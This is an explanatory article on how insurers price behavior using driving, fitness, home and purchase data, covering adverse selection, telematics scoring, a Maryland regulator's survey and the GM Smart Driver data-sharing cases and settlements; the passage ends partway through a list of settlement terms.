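# Driving, Fitness, Home and Purchase Data in Insurance: How Insurers Price Behavior and What the Risks Are

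## What is behavioral underwriting, and why do insurers want it?

Behavioral underwriting means using records of what a person does, such as how hard they brake, how long they sleep or what they buy, to set the terms of their insurance. These terms can include whether the insurer accepts them, their risk class, their premium and any discount. Insurers have always asked applicants about themselves, but phones, cars, watches and household devices now measure behavior continually. This lets insurers price some behavior that they once had to guess from a person's age and address.

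The records fall into four kinds. *Telematics for Usage Based Insurance*, by the lawyer Raether (2025), defines driving data as speed, hard braking, hard acceleration and the time of each trip. Body data means heart rate, sleep and activity levels from a fitness tracker, which a life or health insurer could use to judge a client's health, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *AI, novel data sources move underwriting into the 21st century*. Home data comes from sensors that detect leaks, smoke or unusual activity. *Insurtech*, a page by the NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, lists these sensors among tools that many consumers already use. Purchase data includes shopping histories and subscriptions. In *Rethinking Risk in a Connected World*, an actuary told Jackson that one health insurer bought a tennis magazine's mailing list to market to its readers because it assumed they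 would make fewer claims.

### Pooling, underwriting and rating

A driver cannot know whether they will crash this year. An insurer with many thousands of similar drivers can predict fairly well how many of them will crash, though not which ones. So each driver pays a modest, fixed sum into a pool, and the insurer uses the pool to cover the few large losses.

An insurer starts with expected cost, which the American Academy of Actuaries' *On Risk Classification* (2011) defines as the sum of each possible payout multiplied by its probability. A driver with a 5% chance of a $10,000 claim in a year, and no chance of any other, has an expected cost of $500 a year. The insurer then adds amounts for bad years, errors in its estimate, expenses and profit. Expected cost describes the average across a group. Most drivers in a $500 class will claim nothing this year, and a few will cost the insurer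 far more than $500.

Underwriting is deciding whether to insure someone and in which risk class, a group of people with similar chances of loss. Rating is calculating an accepted customer's premium from a set of factors. Not everyone separates the two, and the legal scholar Sayre (2022) counts both eligibility and price as underwriting. The distinction can still matter a good deal to a customer. Some insurers told Maryland's regulator that they use telematics, the recording and sending of driving data, only for rating, according to Insurance Journal's *Maryland Unveils Details of Telematics Programs, Practices and Popularity* (2025). At those companies, a poor driving score can affect the price of a policy but not the decision to issue it.

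A discount lowers the standard premium and a surcharge raises it. A refused applicant must go elsewhere, at worst to what NAIC's *Glossary of Insurance Terms* calls assigned risk, a government pool for business that ordinary insurers have declined. American driving programs began by offering only discounts, and insurers promised that premiums would not rise. That changed when Progressive, the leading US company in the field, announced in its 2014 annual report that it was raising rates for a small number of drivers (PropertyCasualty360, *The Other Telematics Shoe Drops*, 2015). Insurers can now use driving data to decide who gets a discount, to supplement older rating factors, or to raise or lower premiums, according to a slide deck by Passmore (2024).

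A discount for some customers can act as a surcharge on the rest. Suppose an insurer raises its standard premium from $700 to $800 and gives $100 off to customers who accept monitoring and drive well. Those customers still pay $700, while everyone else pays $100 more, although no bill lists a surcharge.

### Adverse selection and moral hazard

Two old problems explain much of insurers' demand for information. The first is adverse selection, the tendency of high-risk people to buy more cover when price does not reflect risk. This can happen even when customers are honest. As the American Academy of Actuaries points out, they only need to act on something the insurer does not know, may not ask about or chooses to ignore.

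The profession's cautionary example is the assessment society of the 19th and early 20th centuries. When a member died, the survivors split the cost of the death benefit equally, whatever their ages. This worked while the members were young. As they aged, deaths and bills became more frequent, new applicants stayed away, and the last members, who had paid in the most, received much less than the society had promised. Life insurers had a milder version of this problem when some kept charging smokers and non-smokers the same rate after most competitors had begun to offer non-smokers lower rates.

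Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care once insured. A driver whose policy pays for every dent has less reason to park carefully. The traditional remedy is a deductible, which makes the customer pay the first part of any loss. Pricing based on behavior is another remedy, because careless driving then costs the driver money before any crash.

A record of last year's driving can help an insurer tell careful drivers from careless ones, which addresses adverse selection. It addresses moral hazard only if future driving will also affect the price, because otherwise it gives drivers no reason to improve.

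### One hundred drivers

In a hypothetical pool of 100 drivers, 80 cost the insurer $500 each a year in claims and 20 cost $1,500 each, but the insurer cannot tell which are which. Total claims are $70,000 a year, so leaving expenses aside, every driver pays $700.

A rival now finds a way to identify the 80 and offers them cover at $550. Each saves $150 by switching. If all 80 leave, the first insurer keeps 20 customers who pay $14,000 in total but cost it $30,000. To break even, it has to charge them $1,500 each, more than twice the old price.

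| | Common price | After the rival's offer |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the 80 low-cost drivers pays | $700 | $550 |
| Each of the 20 high-cost drivers pays | $700 | $1,500 |
| Total premiums | $70,000 | $74,000 |
| Total claims | $70,000 | $70,000 |

Nobody drives differently, and claims have not fallen. The 80 drivers are better off by $12,000 in total, and the other 20 are worse off by $16,000. The rival keeps the $4,000 difference until another competitor undercuts it.

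In practice, customers leave in stages. If only 40 of the 80 switch at first, the first insurer has 60 drivers who cost $50,000, and its break-even price rises to about $833. That makes the rival's offer more tempting to the other 40. Actuaries call this a price spiral, in which each increase meant to cover a shortfall drives out more of the people who cost less than they pay.

Cather (2018), in *Cream Skimming*, builds a model along these lines and applies it to two American cases, credit-based insurance scores in the 1990s and, later, telematics. In both, he finds, rival insurers quickly copied the innovation to avoid being left with the customers nobody else wanted. This is probably the best explanation of why insurers want behavioral data even when they have doubts about it. An insurer that doesn't sort customers by risk while its competitors do loses low-risk customers to them. Pricing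 by mileage could set off the same process. Accidents rise with the amount of driving, but ordinary premiums track it only weakly, so per-mile policies might draw low-mileage drivers out of the common pool. *Selection and Unraveling in Automobile Insurance* investigates this possibility.

Cather concludes that restricting new rating factors may work against the interests of many consumers. In the example, it would do so for 80 of them.

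Insurers may fear adverse selection too much. Thomas (2017), in *Insurance and adverse selection*, argues from simple arithmetic that insurance works better with some of it. Suppose cover is optional, and 60 low-cost drivers buy it at $500 while 10 of the 20 high-cost drivers buy it at $1,500. These 70 policies cover $45,000 of losses. Suppose a ban then forces insurers to charge both groups the same price, and 15 of the low-cost buyers drop out while all 20 high-cost drivers buy. There are now only 65 policies, at about $808 each, but they cover $52,500 of losses. If the purpose of insurance is to compensate people who suffer losses, the second market serves it better. The result depends on how people respond to price, and reverses if fewer than 30 low-cost drivers stay. Adverse selection is a real threat to an individual insurer, but banning a rating factor does not always leave the public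 with less protection.

### Two ideas of a fair price

Whether the 20 drivers have a complaint depends on what fairness requires. Actuarial fairness is the principle that each person's premium should match that person's expected cost, so $500 and $1,500 are the right prices, and the old $700 premium overcharged the other 80 drivers. Solidarity is the principle that people with different risks should share costs, with lower-risk people subsidizing higher-risk people, so charging everyone $700 was acceptable.

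*α-Fair Insurance Pricing* (Zhang, Liu and Shi, 2026) expresses actuarial fairness and solidarity as formulas. Let *Y* be a customer's loss, *X* the characteristics that everyone agrees an insurer may use, and *D* those that a regulator might want to keep out of the price. The actuarially fair premium is E[*Y* | *X*, *D*], the average loss among people with the same *X* and *D*. The solidarity premium is E[*Y* | *X*], the average loss among people with the same *X*, whatever their *D*. Most of the political argument about insurance data is about which characteristics belong in *X* and which in *D*.

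A compromise can limit the gap between premiums without eliminating it. Zhang and colleagues call a set of prices α-fair if, among people with the same *X*, the lowest premium is at least α times the highest. An α of 1 means they all pay the same price, and an α of 0 puts no limit on the gap. For the 100 drivers, α = 0.5 would permit break-even prices of about $583 and $1,167. The formula doesn't determine what α should be, but the paper cites evidence that the public prefers a middle option, in which prices broadly reflect risk and those who would otherwise pay the most get some subsidy.

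### From stand-ins to measurements

Car insurers traditionally sort drivers by facts that are cheap to collect and hard to fake. They use age as a proxy for experience and caution, postcode for traffic, theft and the roads a person probably uses, and, more controversially, credit history for how responsible someone is. The driving record is the closest of these to a measure of how someone drives, but it includes only violations that police caught and crashes that somebody reported.

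None of these has to cause accidents for an insurer to use it. The Actuarial Standards Board's *Risk Classification*, a draft revision of the standard that binds US actuaries, requires a rational explanation that the link between a factor and the risk is not "obscure, irrelevant, or arbitrary", but expressly does not require proof that the factor causes the risk. For example, the American Academy of Actuaries found considerable evidence that credit history predicts car insurance claims. Wykle (2023), in *Risk Classification*, replies that few people would expect credit scoring to change how anyone drives, so banning it would not change the number or cost of accidents. In his view, credit scoring adds expense and merely redistributes premiums, much as the rival did with the 100 drivers.

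In 2011 the Academy listed "driving pattern", along with moral character, among the things insurers usually could not determine objectively. Telematics now lets insurers measure how people drive, and they claim two benefits from doing so.

One reason insurers want behavioral data is accuracy. Progressive's chief executive called usage-based insurance, in which the price depends partly on how much or how a person drives, "our most predictive rating variable", as Carrier Management (2023) reported. Root, an American car insurer built on driving data, uses almost the same words in its *Letter to Shareholders* for 2025. Both companies have a product to sell, but modeling work supports their claim. *Prescriptive Optimization for Adaptive Auto-insurance Pricing with Telematics Data* (2026) found driving features highly predictive of whether a customer would make a claim. Insurers must still infer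 risk from what sensors measure, such as braking. *A Portfolio-Anchored Frequency-Severity Risk Index for Trip and Driver Assessment* (2026) notes that telematics data rarely includes any record of how risky a given trip or moment was. A hard stop may mean that the driver was following too closely, or that a child ran into the road.

The other claim is that customers can control the behavior being priced. A driver can slow down but can't change their age. In its letter, Root promises to show customers what determines their rates and give them the means to lower them. Actuaries have traditionally been wary of factors that customers can control, because a customer may change the factor without changing the risk. The Academy's example is gym membership, which anyone can buy and never use. Attendance records would be better evidence, and measured changes in body build better still. Sensor data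 appeals to insurers because a year of driving is harder to fake than an answer on a form.

How much control customers have depends on the factor. *From Explaining to Enabling* (2026) used synthetic data modeled on a Canadian program of about 100,000 policies to work out what a driver could change to lower a predicted claim rate. One driver, who mostly drove in the evening rush hour and had at least one extreme acceleration and braking event, had a predicted rate of 22% a year. Milder changes brought the prediction below the 20% target, but the model's uncertainty range still extended above it. One of the recommendations that reliably met the target cut the prediction by 54.5%, but it included giving up rush-hour driving altogether. That advice works for a retiree but not for someone whose shift ends at five. Dorothy Andrews, an actuary at the NAIC, makes a similar point to Jackson about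 night driving, which may signal risk but may be unavoidable for someone on the graveyard shift.

Even critics of the industry see potential benefits. In the Consumer Federation of America's *Letter to NAIC Property and Casualty Committee on Telematics* (2025), consumer representatives told state regulators that telematics could match rates to risk more closely and reduce the use of unfair socioeconomic factors, if regulators oversee it properly. Oversight matters because insurers can keep using credit scores alongside driving scores.

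### Three routes to the insurer

Insurers collect behavioral data most visibly through programs that customers join. A driver installs an app, plugs in a device or switches on a car feature, usually for a discount. Root says that 82% of its eligible direct customers opt in. An insurer that relies on these programs learns only about people who agreed to take part and who know they are being monitored. Andrew Larocque, an actuary who shares his own driving data for a discount, told Jackson that this knowledge "may cause us to drive differently".

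An insurer can also buy the data from a third party. LexisNexis, a large data broker, launched a service that gives American car insurers a consumer's existing driving data in near-real time, with Root as its first customer, according to Coverager's *Next-gen rating models*. CollisionWeek's *Usage-Based Insurance* reported that the analytics company Verisk signed an agreement with Ford in March 2022 to supply insurers in the UK, France, Germany, Italy and Spain with data from connected cars. Insurers want this data because it lets them price a new customer on past driving at the moment of the quote, without months of monitoring first.

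The third route is through a device or app that the customer acquired for another purpose, such as a car or a step-counting watch, but whose records also interest insurers. Sometimes the owner chooses to share them. Toyota drivers, for example, can share their car's data with Root in return for an instant quote, according to Coverager's *Root reports Q4 2025 results*. In other cases, the owner agreed to data sharing only when setting up the device, perhaps years before shopping for insurance. The manufacturer may then sell the records to a broker, which sells them to the insurer.

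## How do car insurers collect and score driving data?

A driver who joins a monitoring program sends the insurer readings from a phone, a plug-in device or the car itself. Software divides the readings into trips and picks out events such as hard stops and phone use. A model turns these into a score, and the insurer converts the score into a rating factor that multiplies the premium. The customer usually sees the effect at renewal. Progressive and State Farm, which both run large American programs, explain the early steps in some detail in their customer guides, but not how much a hard stop adds to the premium.

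### From sensor to trip

Progressive's Snapshot collects data through either a phone app or a device that plugs into the car's diagnostic port, according to Progressive's *Snapshot Program Details*. The app calculates speed from GPS and starts recording automatically once the phone has moved fast enough and far enough, according to the *Snapshot FAQ*. Allstate's Drivewise app starts recording after the car has traveled at 15 mph or more for at least a minute, Bankrate reports.

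A phone that detects trips by movement alone can record a bus ride as a drive. State Farm's Drive Safe & Save program avoids this by mailing customers a small Bluetooth beacon for the windshield. The app records only trips in the car with the beacon, according to State Farm's *Have Drive Safe & Save™ questions?* If two linked phones are in the car, the first to connect records the trip, whoever is driving. Owners of some Ford and Lincoln models from 2020 onward can let the car send the data instead.

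The raw records can contain many errors. *Data Mining of Telematics Data* (Chan, Tseung and colleagues, 2023) examines records from more than 1,600 devices in cars that a large European insurer covered in Romania. Each device logged the time, position and speed once a minute. Some entries arrived out of order. Heavy rain, tall buildings or metallic window tint sometimes made the GPS inaccurate, and some entries put the car at coordinates (0,0), in the sea off West Africa. Turning the key did not reliably mark the start or end of a trip, because a device might still be calibrating or a driver might leave the engine idling. When the researchers matched the insurer's list of trips to the raw log, the times differed by between a second and several days.

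### What counts as an event

Snapshot counts a hard brake when a car loses about 7 mph or more within a second, which is the rate of slowing from 35 mph to a stop in five seconds. It counts a fast start when a car gains about 9 mph or more within a second. The program also tracks total minutes driven, minutes driven between midnight and 4 a.m. on weekends, handheld phone use (in the app only) and "trip regularity", which is how often someone drives at the same time of day for the same length of time. Its listed factors do not include speeding. State Farm's app flags drivers who exceed the limit by 8 mph or more, but the company says that not everything the app displays affects the discount. USAA describes a score based only on phone handling, hand-held calls and harsh braking.

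The thresholds are a matter of choice. The Romanian devices recorded a harsh event at half the acceleration of gravity, or about 11 mph per second. Braking at 8 mph per second would therefore count against a Snapshot customer, but the Romanian devices would not record it as a harsh event.

Phone use is a newer factor in driving scores. Progressive (2019) began factoring it into prices for new app customers in five states and planned to extend this nationwide that year. An app cannot detect who is holding the phone, so it has to infer distraction from other signals. State Farm's app records distraction when the car is moving, the phone is moving inside the car and the phone's screen is on.

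Snapshot also collects location. Progressive tells customers that location does not affect their Snapshot result but "may be used for underwriting purposes". Progressive can therefore use the same app for both rating and underwriting, and a customer who looks only at the score will miss the second use.

### When the record is wrong

State Farm lists ways its test can wrongly flag a driver as distracted. A passenger may be using the phone that is recording the trip, or the phone may be sliding around on a seat with its screen lit.

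Apps can also mistake a passenger for the driver. When two members of a household ride together, Snapshot's app is supposed to identify the driver. If it records the trip for both, the passenger can correct it in the app. According to the Maryland Insurance Administration's *Telematics Survey Report* (2025), most insurers in the state allow similar corrections, but in many cases the customer has only a few days to report the mistake. A driver who never opens the app will probably miss the deadline. State Farm's customers can also challenge a wrong speed limit by emailing the time of the trip and the posted limit. The company may take up to 30 days to check, and then corrects the limit for all users.

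Evasive braking is harder to correct in the record than a mislabeled trip. Progressive's FAQ explains how to relabel a trip, but not how to contest a single stop. Progressive says in *Welcome to Snapshot* that a few unavoidable hard stops "won't affect your rate significantly", and Allstate similarly tells Canadian customers that its app looks for frequent hard braking. This is statistically reasonable, since even careful drivers sometimes have to make an emergency stop, but seldom every day. It is less reassuring for people who drive through crowded streets every day, where justified stops are also frequent.

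### From events to a score

To decide how much each event should count, actuaries compare past drivers' records with their claims. A common model has the form

expected claims = exp(*b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …),

where each *x* is a feature of the driver, the car or the driving, and each *b* is a weight that the actuary estimates from the data. Because the exponential of a sum is a product, each feature multiplies the prediction by its own factor, which suits the way insurers build premiums.

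*Telematics Combined Actuarial Neural Networks for Cross-Sectional and Longitudinal Claim Count Data* (2023) fits a model of this kind with 13 driving features. Its weights imply that, other things being equal, a car whose highest recorded speed was one standard deviation above average had about 11% more expected claims. A share of driving between 8 p.m. and midnight that was one standard deviation above average added about 8%. For driving between midnight and 6 a.m., the increase was only 2%, though that figure mixes weeknights with weekends. A higher typical average speed lowered expected claims by about 14%, perhaps because it indicates open roads.

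In the same model, adding driving data made some older rating factors less useful, but not all of them. The weight on years since licensing shrank from −0.106 to −0.054, so about half of what experience had seemed to predict was reflected in how, when and how far people drove. The weight on past claims also fell, while the weight on being male, which was small to begin with, grew.

The paper also tested neural networks, which can find combinations of features that nobody specified in advance. These predicted claims better than the simpler models on all three measures of accuracy. The researchers then scrambled one input at a time to see how much the best network's predictions suffered. The five inputs that mattered most were all from the conventional list, including the age of the vehicle. (That list did include the distance actually driven, which an insurer without telematics would have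 to take on trust.)

Chan and colleagues got a result more favorable to telematics. In their Romanian data, conventional factors barely improved on a model that used only how long each policy had run, cutting its error score from 0.8520 to 0.8498. Adding driving features improved the predictions further. Vehicle age mattered little, which surprised the researchers, and drivers' declared home region was a poor guide for those who often drove elsewhere. Among the most useful driving features were the time of day and a table of how often each car moved between speed bands from one minute to the next. With those features in the model, the count of hard brakes only just passed the test for inclusion, so hard braking may partly be a crude measure of erratic speed.

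They also found that claims rise roughly with the square root of distance. A person who drives twice as far as a neighbor would have about 41% more claims, not 100% more, so an insurer that charged strictly by the mile would overcharge people who drive a lot.

Together, the two papers suggest that driving data improves predictions but works best alongside conventional factors, and that its value varies between groups of customers. *A Portfolio-Anchored Frequency-Severity Risk Index for Trip and Driver Assessment* points out that most of this research predicts how often people claim but neglects how much each claim costs. A score built this way might be better at finding drivers who cause minor damage than the few who will cause a catastrophic injury.

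Customers see a much simpler result. Nine of the 16 insurers with programs in the Maryland survey use a scale from 0 to 100, and four calculate a discount factor directly. The score customers see may not be the one that sets their price. State Farm's app, for example, shows a safety score for the past two weeks, but the company says this score is not directly related to the discount.

### From score to renewal price

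Suppose two people share a policy with a standard premium of $1,200. One agrees to monitoring and earns a factor of 0.85. The other declines, and the insurer assigns a neutral factor of 1.00. Most of the Maryland insurers would average the two factors, which gives 0.925 and a premium of $1,110.

If the second person also joined and scored 1.10, the average would be 0.975 and the premium $1,170. The household would pay $60 more for giving the insurer better information, so it saves money by keeping its worse driver out of the program. Progressive prevents this for customers who use the app by requiring every driver on the policy to enroll.

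A driver's bill can rise at the first renewal if a smaller discount replaces the sign-up discount. State Farm takes 10% off at enrollment and later offers up to 30% off, based on as much as a year of driving, according to its *Save with Drive Safe & Save®*. A driver with a $1,200 premium would start at $1,080. If the driving data then earned a discount of only 5%, the renewal price would be $1,140. That $60 increase would not break State Farm's promise that the program "will not add a surcharge".

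Progressive's Snapshot program can add a surcharge. Customers who quit within 45 days lose the sign-up discount and return to the standard rate. If they quit later, Progressive uses the driving data it has to set the renewal price and charges extra if it has too little. Earlier versions of the program generally monitored customers for one policy period, while the newest monitors them for as long as they stay enrolled. For some customers, Progressive can get a driving record from an approved outside source, and it uses that record to set their price from the start.

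Other premium changes at renewal may make the effect of the driving score hard to see. The American Property Casualty Insurance Association (APCIA, 2025), an insurers' trade group, gave an example in its comments on the Maryland Insurance Administration's draft bulletin, *Clarification of Requirements for Insurers' Use of Telematics Programs* (2025). In the example, a premium rises from $900 to $1,100, and telematics accounts for $100 of the increase. The insurer could describe that $100 as 11.1% of the old premium or as 57.1% of the $175 increase that it must explain to the customer. APCIA asked the regulator which description it preferred.

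### How often the price goes up

*Insurance Companies Claim Telematics Will Save You Money on Auto Insurance* (DeLong, 2025) lists Allstate, GEICO, Liberty Mutual, Progressive and Travelers as companies that raise premiums for poor driving scores. American Family, Farmers, Nationwide, State Farm and USAA say they do not. Companies disclose less about how often they raise premiums. Progressive says "most" Snapshot customers earn a discount, but its FAQ does not give the share whose premiums increase. Consumer guides cite a figure of about 20%, which they attribute to the company.

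The best public evidence comes from Maryland, where drivers had complained to the state's insurance regulator about inaccurate data and rising premiums. In December 2024 the regulator surveyed 18 insurers that together held 80.9% of the state's car insurance market by premium. Sixteen of them had telematics programs. The survey left out policies that charge only by the mile.

| Year | Policies in force | Enrolled in telematics | Share enrolled |
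|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2,200,046 | 208,833 | 9.49% |
| 2022 | 2,259,843 | 279,984 | 12.39% |
| 2023 | 2,296,713 | 303,845 | 13.23% |

The number of enrolled policies grew by 45.5% in two years, but nearly seven in eight policies were still not enrolled. At renewal in 2023, telematics lowered the premium on 82,170 enrolled policies (31.16%) and raised it on 62,233 (23.6%). Premiums on the other 45% or so did not change.

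These percentages cover 263,703 policies, about 40,000 fewer than the total enrolled, because the regulator excluded programs that never change the price at renewal. They also leave out customers who canceled or left the program during the year, some of whom may have left because of a bad score. The "no change" group is too large because it includes people who joined in 2023 and did not renew until 2024. The regulator counted changes in the telematics factor even when the whole premium moved the other way for other reasons. Among policies that telematics affected, about 57% had decreases and 43% had increases.

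The regulator's summary of the survey lists 46 data elements that insurers collect, though no single insurer necessarily collects all of them. The elements include speed, braking and location, but also altitude, fuel, seatbelt use, turn signals, hands-free calls, the type of phone and "forced autopilot disengagements". Eleven of the 16 insurers have a third party collect the data, and five collect it themselves. Many keep it for 5 to 25 years, and a few keep it indefinitely unless the law sets a limit. Insurers told the regulator that old data helps them design future products and support proposed rates.

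All 16 insurers said their processes were fully automated and used some form of scoring, although the regulator's more detailed breakdown has one insurer that uses none. Nine had a written governance program for the algorithms or AI in their telematics, and two were preparing one. Three had none, including one that said it used no AI, and two did not answer directly. Some insurers were therefore changing prices by algorithm at the end of 2024 without written rules for overseeing it.

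### Do customers save money?

Insurers say customers get a discount for taking part, can earn a larger one by driving well, and receive feedback that makes them safer. APCIA emphasizes safety most, and warns that badly designed rules could discourage companies from offering programs at all. Whether monitored drivers do become safer is a separate question with its own evidence. Insurers also argue that telematics lets them price what people do on the road instead of relying on proxies, as a Nationwide executive did in Insurance Business' *Telematics policy draft faces pushback*.

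DeLong, who works for the Consumer Federation of America, shares its view that telematics could in theory make prices fairer, but he complains that insurers exaggerate the savings and still use factors such as marital status and job title. Companies advertise discounts of up to 30% or 40%, but he writes that customers can get these maximums only by driving perfectly. Averages can also overstate the savings. In 2019 Progressive put the average saving at $130 a year "of those who save", which leaves out everyone who saved nothing or paid more.

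The Maryland survey counted premium changes at a single year's renewals. It did not compare what drivers paid with what they would have paid outside the program, so it cannot support DeLong's conclusion that most drivers in these programs did not save money. Someone who earned a 20% discount in 2022 and kept it in 2023 would probably appear under "no change", despite saving money in both years. The regulator's estimate that enrolling gives a driver a roughly 31% chance of a lower premium has a similar problem. The survey is better evidence against advertising slogans that mention only savings, because almost a quarter of the policies counted became more expensive because of telematics.

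The survey did not ask how large the changes were, which would help to settle whether enrolled customers benefited as a group. They did well if the typical decrease was $200 and the typical increase $40, but badly if the amounts were reversed. Consumer Federation of America (2025) has asked the Maryland regulator to collect the average increase and the average decrease in its next report, along with participants' incomes and ZIP codes. It also wants to know how many customers insurers rejected, canceled or declined to renew because of their driving data.

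## How did driving data reach insurers without drivers knowing?

General Motors (GM) sold driving records from millions of American cars to two data brokers, LexisNexis and Verisk, which turned them into reports for insurers. The records came from Smart Driver, a feature GM offered from about 2016 to 2024 with the promise that it would help people drive better. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, said many drivers did not know they had joined it. Texas has separately accused the insurer Allstate of gathering driving data through code inside unrelated phone apps.

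Most of the public detail about GM comes from government complaints, which give only one side. GM settled the FTC, California and multistate cases before trial, so no court decided whether it had misled anyone. In *GM reaches settlement agreement with FTC on Smart Driver* (2025), the company confirmed that it had run the program and had "telematics relationships" with LexisNexis and Verisk, and that it ended the program and those relationships in 2024. It said it had created Smart Driver to promote safer driving and dropped it because of customer feedback.

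### Three screens at the dealership

Smart Driver was part of OnStar, GM's connected-car service, which began in 1996 as a way to reach help in an emergency. Smart Driver awarded badges for good driving and tracked "streaks". GM tried to enroll buyers at the dealership, and the FTC's *Complaint* describes the three screens they saw.

The first screen asked the buyer to accept OnStar's terms. Anyone who tried to decline got a warning that this would switch off all services, including automatic crash response. The second screen had a single button to accept both Smart Driver and alerts about things like tire pressure and oil changes, so a buyer could not get the alerts without Smart Driver. The third screen summarized the buyer's choices but listed only "Notifications", so even a customer who read the printout at home would not have learned from it that the car was now recording their driving.

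One customer later told GM, "Had I been aware of it, I definitely would not have selected it." Oregon, which led the states' case with Washington, alleged that GM also told 370,000 enrolled drivers they were not signed up (Constantin, 2026, *GM to pay $220m to settle claims it sold Smart Driver data*).

From May 2018, GM told customers in its privacy statement that it might share data with usage-based insurance providers if the customer had chosen their service or authorized them to request it. The FTC argued that a reasonable reader would expect GM to ask again before sharing the data. California alleged that GM flatly denied selling data about behavior or location in its privacy notice for the state.

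### What left the car

The FTC's complaint against GM describes two separate streams of data, and the stream that recorded a driver's location every three seconds did not go to the insurance brokers. News reports often said that GM sent this location data to insurers.

That stream recorded a car's position, speed and heading from the moment the ignition came on, precisely enough to show one car circling a hospital parking garage. By 2019 it also included an identifier that linked one car's trips together. It eventually covered about nine million vehicles. GM licensed the data to Wejo, a British data company, and later to the consulting firm Jacobs. Their customers used it for things such as planning roads, outdoor advertising and choosing sites for shops.

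The second stream, the one that reached the insurance brokers, came from cars enrolled in Smart Driver. It included events such as hard braking, hard acceleration, seat belt use and speeds over 80 mph, and GM sent it out at the end of each trip.

| Buyer | Contract with GM | Driving events | Precise location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verisk | December 2016 | Yes, with name and address | No |
| LexisNexis | August 2019 | Yes, with name and address | Yes, where each event happened |
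| Wejo, then Jacobs | 2018, then January 2024 | Yes | Yes, every three seconds |

These dates come from the FTC. Oregon said GM first sold data to Verisk in 2015, and California said sales of its residents' data began in 2020.

Switching off the ignition counted as an event, so GM sent LexisNexis the locations where people parked, which could be a clinic, a church or a friend's house. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that LexisNexis did not use these locations in its driver ratings. GM's contract with Verisk, the other buyer, barred GM from sending them. When investigators asked why it had treated the two buyers differently, GM said the contracts required it.

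GM made about $20 million from the two brokers nationwide. The states' claims cover nearly 10.3 million drivers, according to Law360's *States Say GM Will Pay $220M To Settle Driver Privacy Claims*, so GM earned roughly $2 per driver. A premium increase could easily cost a driver more than that in a month.

### The reports, and how drivers found out

Both brokers used the car's identification number to match events to a person, and their reports typically covered six months. LexisNexis reports listed every event with its date and time, and some drivers found hundreds of entries. LexisNexis told the New York Times that it also produced a risk score, which insurers could use as one factor among many.

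These records were cruder than those of the voluntary programs. An 80 mph threshold is the same whatever the speed limit, so driving 81 mph on an empty highway with a limit of 80 would count, but driving 60 mph past a school would not. The drivers also got no feedback on how an insurer might see them. GM told customers that Smart Driver was "not intended as an assessment of your compliance with driving laws".

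Many people learned of the reports only when an insurer refused them, canceled their policy or raised their premium, and sent a notice naming the broker. Temeika Clay's premium, for example, rose by 80% after GM shared 603 records of her driving (Volvoikar, 2026). It is unclear how much of the increase the report caused, since insurers change premiums for many reasons at once.

On March 11, 2024, the Times reported that carmakers were sharing driving data with insurers and that some customers had paid more as a result. Its reporter later found that she and her husband had enrolled in GM's Smart Driver at a dealership, on a screen neither remembered seeing. GM stopped sending data to LexisNexis and Verisk on March 20, kept sending driving events to Jacobs until April 5, and shut Smart Driver down completely in June.

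California's privacy agency asked GM in 2023 what data its cars collected and who received it. According to the state's complaint, GM mentioned harmless recipients, such as emergency responders, and left out both brokers.

It is still unclear how many drivers paid more. The FTC wrote that "many consumers" received notices but gave no total. It appears that no drivers in California paid more. State law forbids insurers from using this kind of driving data to set rates, and investigators found that insurers had not ordered reports on California drivers.

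### What the Fair Credit Reporting Act does

The notices exist because of the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), a 1970 federal law. It applies to consumer reporting agencies, which are companies that sell reports about individuals for decisions on insurance, credit or jobs. In its complaint, the FTC treats both LexisNexis and Verisk as consumer reporting agencies.

The act lets an agency sell a report to an insurer that is deciding on a person's cover, and it does not require the person's permission first. Most of its protections work afterwards:

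- **Access.** Anyone can ask an agency for the file it holds on them. Michigan Public's *General Motors agrees to not sell driver behavior data for five years* passes on the Times's advice to request one from both LexisNexis and Verisk.
- **Dispute.** If a person challenges an entry, the agency must investigate without charge, normally within 30 days, and correct or delete anything that it finds wrong or cannot verify.
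- **Notice.** An insurer that takes an "adverse action" because of a report must tell the customer, name the agency and explain the rights to a free copy and to a dispute. Adverse actions include refusals, cancellations and higher charges.

The right to dispute is a weak remedy for driving data. Drivers can use it to remove a trip that someone else's car made, but it does little about a justified hard stop, because the entry is accurate. It is similarly weak when spouses share one car, because a record tied to the car does not show which of them was driving.

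The notice requirement also has a gap. In *Safeco v. Burr* (2007), a case about credit reports, the Supreme Court held that a first quote can be an adverse action, but only if the customer would have paid less if the insurer had not looked at the report. For example, an insurer might charge a driver $1,000 without a driving report. If the report raises the price to $1,150, the insurer must send a notice. If the price stays at $1,000 while drivers with better reports pay $850, the insurer does not have to send one, and the driver may never learn that the report exists.

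These limits help explain why the governments focused on how GM obtained and sold the data. The FTC relied on its general power over unfair and deceptive practices. California argued that the FCRA mainly requires companies that supply data to consumer reporting agencies to be accurate and respond to disputes. It said the act leaves states free to punish those companies for misleading customers or selling their data without an opt-out.

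### What GM agreed to

The FTC announced a complaint against GM and a proposed settlement in January 2025. It was the agency's first case about data from connected vehicles, and the order became final in January 2026. For five years, GM may not give location or driving data to any consumer reporting agency, even with the customer's consent. For 20 years, it must get express consent before it collects, uses or shares such data, with exceptions such as sending a car's location to emergency services. GM must also let all US consumers obtain and delete their data, and let them turn off precise location tracking if their car allows it.

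The order also requires GM to delete data it already collected without express consent. GM must ask the companies that received this data to delete it too, though it cannot force them to, and must stop sharing data with any company that does not confirm it received the request.

GM paid the FTC nothing. When a member of the public asked for compensation for drivers, the FTC (2026) replied that the Supreme Court's decision in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* prevented it from obtaining money in this case. GM could face a penalty of up to $51,744 for each violation of the order, according to *Caught secretly selling car owners' driving data* (Hetzner, 2025).

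The insurers' trade group APCIA and the Consumer Data Industry Association asked the FTC to drop the five-year ban. They argued that it would hurt customers, limit competition in usage-based insurance and burden smaller insurers. The FTC answered that GM owners could still earn discounts by sending data directly to their insurer through an app or a plug-in device. That preserves the discounts but doesn't help smaller insurers, which may find it cheaper to buy a broker's data than to build their own program. The data association also objected that the ban would deprive consumers of their FCRA rights. That argument is hard to accept, because those rights protect people from errors and misuse in reports, and a driver with no report needs them much less.

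California's settlement followed in May 2026. GM agreed to pay $12.75 million, the largest penalty so far under the California Consumer Privacy Act. The California Attorney General's *When It Comes to Data Privacy* (2026) lists the other terms, which were subject to court approval:

- GM must stop selling driving data to consumer reporting agencies for five years.
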